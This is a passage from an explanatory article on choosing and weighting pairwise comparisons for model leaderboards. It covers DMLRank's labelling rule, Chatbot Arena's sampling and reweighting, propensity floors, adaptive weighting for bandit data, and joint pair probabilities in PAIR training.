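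### Replacing lopsided pairs with closer ones

If the Bradley–Terry model holds, a platform can also learn about a lopsided pair through a third item, as in the circuit example. Suppose A beats B 99% of the time and item C lies halfway between them in score. With n labels, using them all on A–B estimates the score gap with a variance of about 101/n, while splitting them evenly between A–C and C–B gives about 48/n. If A beats B only 95% of the time, comparing them directly is better, with a variance of about 21/n against 26/n. Going through C gives the lower variance once A wins more than about 96.5% of the time.

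There is some support for showing people mostly closely matched pairs. *Chatbot Arena* reports that the platform concentrated votes on pairs of models with similar performance, because their outcomes were more uncertain. But using a chain of these close comparisons to infer how unevenly matched models compare depends on the statistical model being right.

### The labelling rule in DMLRank

Frauen and colleagues derive the same kind of rule for their DMLRank estimator, which corrects predicted scores with weighted residuals. A leaderboard has several scores, so their plan minimises the sum of the scores' variances. For each prompt and pair of models, the probability of asking for a label is

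q = √(t/(λc)), kept between α and 1.

For binary labels, t is the label variance s² times the sum of the squared derivatives of all the scores with respect to the pair's preference probability. A search finds the value of λ that makes the expected cost equal the budget. The platform then makes a separate random draw for each pair, so one prompt can get several labels or none.

Frauen and colleagues explain that the rule favours pairs on which people disagree and pairs that strongly influence the scores. These two criteria conflict for Bradley–Terry scores. As a pair becomes more lopsided, the derivative grows faster than the disagreement shrinks, so lopsided pairs get more labels, as pair 4 did above.

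They compared the rule with choosing pairs at random on simulated data with 1,500 prompts and a budget of 2,000. The table gives mean squared errors multiplied by 100, with 95% intervals over 50 runs.

| Score | DMLRank rule | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 0.130 ± 0.031 | 0.141 ± 0.030 |
| Bradley–Terry | 2.861 ± 0.670 | 2.974 ± 0.585 |
| Rank centrality | 0.017 ± 0.004 | 0.020 ± 0.005 |

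The rule had the lower average error for all three scores, by 8%, 4% and 15%. Frauen and colleagues say that it outperforms random collection, but the intervals overlap almost completely. If the rule made no difference and the three results were independent, it would still have the lower error on all three scores one time in eight. People labelled the same prompts under both plans, so comparing the plans within each run would have been a more sensitive test.

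The theory predicts small gains here. In the four-pair example, the best plan beats equal propensities by only 7% for the average preference and 12% for the average log-odds. The rule could help more in a test with a few very lopsided pairs or with labels that differ widely in cost.

### How Chatbot Arena chooses and weights pairs

The 2024 paper behind the leaderboard proposes an adaptive rule. If a pair of models has m votes so far, and ŝ is the estimated standard deviation of its weighted votes, the platform picks that pair with probability proportional to

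ŝ/√m − ŝ/√(m + 1).

This is how much one more vote would narrow the pair's confidence interval. The expression shrinks quickly as votes accumulate. At the same ŝ, a pair with 10 votes is about 30 times as likely to be chosen as a pair with 100, so the rule mostly evens out the vote counts across pairs.

*Chatbot Arena* tests the rule on votes simulated from a Bradley–Terry model fitted to 213,576 real votes. Random sampling needed 6,800 votes to estimate the table of win rates to a precision of 0.2, about 54% more than the adaptive rule's 4,400. It needed 17,200 votes to estimate the Bradley–Terry scores to a precision of 0.3, only 5% more than the adaptive rule's 16,400. The rule narrows intervals for individual pairs, whereas each score combines votes from many pairs.

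When fitting the scores, the paper also divides each vote's loss by the probability of sampling the pair voted on, so that every pair has equal weight on average.

The leaderboard's current policy is simpler. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the leaderboard typically samples publicly available models with equal probability, with adjustments for leaderboard integrity and user experience. Every comparison must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of comparisons must be between two public models.

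Arena still reweights votes. A July 2025 entry in its *Leaderboard Changelog* introduces weights inversely proportional to how often comparisons appear, because new models have few votes and retired ones can't collect more. If one pair has 2,000 votes and another has 20, strict inverse weighting makes each vote on the second count 100 times as much. According to the entry, the weights raise the variance and widen the confidence intervals, so more models tie.

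Arena's claim that its scores remain unbiased however it sets the sampling probabilities is too strong. Voters never compared a model that the site retired in 2024 with one that it added in 2026, and reweighting the existing votes can't make up for the missing ones. Any comparison between the two therefore depends on the Bradley–Terry model.

Weighting by pair also can't correct for changes in who votes or what they ask. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary chats into comparisons, and in May it began to count the votes from these chats. Arena found that the chats have longer and harder prompts, and that voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. It added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry fit. This correction works if each bias shifts the log-odds by the same amount in every comparison.

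### When the first model is wrong

The best plan depends on μ, which the labels are collected to estimate. Frauen and colleagues suggest getting a first estimate of μ from old comparisons or an AI judge. If that estimate is overconfident about a pair, the plan for average preference will give that pair too few labels.

If the first model predicts 0.999 for pair 4 when the true value is 0.95, the plan shows the pair in only 2.3% of rounds. The variance is then 0.25, which is higher than under the platform's original propensities. With 100 rounds, there is a 10% chance that pair 4 never appears, in which case the data cannot reveal the mistake.

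A lower limit on the propensities protects against errors in the first model. With a limit of 10%, the variance in this example falls from 0.25 to 0.16, almost the lowest possible value. If the first model had been right about pair 4, the limit would have raised the variance by only 7%. The limit also keeps every weight p/q at or below 2.5. Unlike clipping the weights, it adds no bias, because the platform actually shows pairs at the raised propensities.

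Frauen and colleagues include such a limit, α, in their rule. They also suggest making a small share of the choices at random, which protects against mistakes that the limit alone would not prevent.

The same overconfidence has the opposite effect for the average log-odds. The plan would give pair 4 far too many labels and the other three pairs too few.

A platform can also pay for a small first sample and use it to plan which labels to buy. *Labels or Preferences?* does this when two AI models have each guessed a true value, such as how polite a message is. For each item, the analyst can buy a person's judgement of which guess is closer, pay more for the true value as well, or buy nothing. The method searches for the probabilities of these three options that minimise the estimate's variance within the budget. The analyst needs some true values, because knowing which guess is closer doesn't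 show how far off both are. The paper proves that its plan is never worse than a natural baseline, even if the first models are poor.

### When early votes change the plan

Many platforms keep changing which pairs people label as votes arrive, which can bias simple averages. Suppose the two answers in a pair are equally good and the platform asks one person. If the first answer wins, the platform shows the pair to nine more people, and if it loses, the platform drops the pair. The first answer's expected share of the votes is 55% after a win and 0% after a loss, so it averages 27.5% when it should be 50%. The average is too low because later votes dilute an early win, but no later votes offset an early loss.

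*Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits* (Zhan, Hadad and colleagues, 2021) reports 1,000 simulations of a learner that chose among five options for 1,000 rounds. The goal was to estimate the value of always choosing one particular option, which was best in 60% of rounds. The direct method's estimates were far too low on average. The doubly robust estimate was unbiased but had high variance and occasional extreme errors, because the learner had nearly stopped trying that option in the other 40% of rounds.

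Weighting by the current propensity removes the bias in the two-answer example if the platform always keeps some chance of showing the pair. Suppose that after a loss it still shows the pair with probability 0.1 in each of the nine remaining rounds, and each label from those rounds gets a weight of ten. The weighted estimate averages 0.55 after a win and 0.45 after a loss, which gives 0.50 overall. But its variance is 0.02 after a win and 0.43 after a loss. The estimate is precise in half of all datasets and very noisy in the other half, so it doesn't follow a bell curve, and an ordinary confidence interval can be wrong.

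The problem fades in long runs if the propensities settle at values that don't depend on chance early results. The confidence intervals in *Chatbot Arena* rely on a condition of this kind, that every pair's sampling probability stays above a fixed positive level and converges to a limit.

Zhan and colleagues propose a way to handle propensities that keep drifting. They compute each round's doubly robust contribution with a model fitted only to earlier rounds, then give less weight to rounds whose contribution is likely to be noisy. They measure noise by v, the expected value of Σ π²/q in that round, where π is the target's probability for each option and q is the option's propensity. One version weights rounds by 1/√v and the other by 1/v.

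Suppose the target is a single pair that the platform shows with probability 0.5 in the first half of the rounds and 0.05 in the second half. Then v is 2 in the first half and 20 in the second. In units of one label's noise variance, a plain average over n rounds has a variance of 11/n. Weighting by 1/√v reduces this to 4.6/n, and weighting by 1/v reduces it to 3.6/n.

The 1/√v weights don't minimise the variance, but they make every round contribute about equally to it. The total is then predictable, and Zhan and colleagues prove that ordinary intervals become valid in large samples. The proof needs two conditions on the plan:

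- The propensities can shrink over time, but more slowly than 1/√t. Ignoring constants, this keeps them above 1% after 10,000 rounds.
- The inverse propensities must end up close to their expected values, which rules out a platform that lets a few early votes decide the plan for good.

The method wasn't designed for human comparisons, but it applies if we treat each pair as one option.

### The chance of seeing both members of a pair

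The plans above choose pairs directly. Some systems instead choose individual items and compare the ones chosen, so the propensity of a pair is the probability that both items are chosen.

Nomand, Voss and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, study how to choose pairs when training language models on mathematics and programming problems. An automatic checker, not a person, marks the answers. The model starts several answers to each problem, and PAIR uses their openings to decide which are worth finishing. The training gradient is an average over pairs of answers, and a pair contributes only if the model finishes both. PAIR divides each pair's contribution by the probability that both answers are finished.

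The probability of observing a pair is the product of the two answers' separate chances only if the system decides whether to finish each answer independently. Suppose it starts four answers and finishes exactly two, chosen at random. It finishes one of six possible pairs, so each pair has probability 1/6, whereas multiplying the answers' separate chances of 1/2 gives 1/4. An analyst who weights by 4 instead of 6 recovers only two-thirds of the total on average. Nomand and colleagues therefore use the actual joint probabilities when they fix the number of finished answers.

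Pairs that share an answer also aren't independent. Ten finished answers give 45 pairs, but one unusual answer affects nine of them. The variance formula in *PAIR* has a separate term for this dependence, and treating the 45 pairs as independent observations usually gives intervals that are too narrow.

With two small models, PAIR scored 1.2 and 1.4 percentage points higher on average than the best competing method. These gains don't isolate the effect of the weights, because practical training also clips the updates, and the proof of unbiasedness doesn't cover clipping. In a separate, more direct check on a fixed set of answers, the unweighted gradient was biased, while the weighted one recovered the full average over pairs.

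The same issue affects human comparisons whenever people find the items themselves. The wine study described earlier multiplied two wines' visibilities to get the pair's propensity. If 20% of customers see each wine, the product is 4% and the weight is 25. If the shop always shows both wines on the same page, the true propensity is 20% and the weight should be 5. If the shop never shows them to the same customer, the true propensity is zero and overlap fails.
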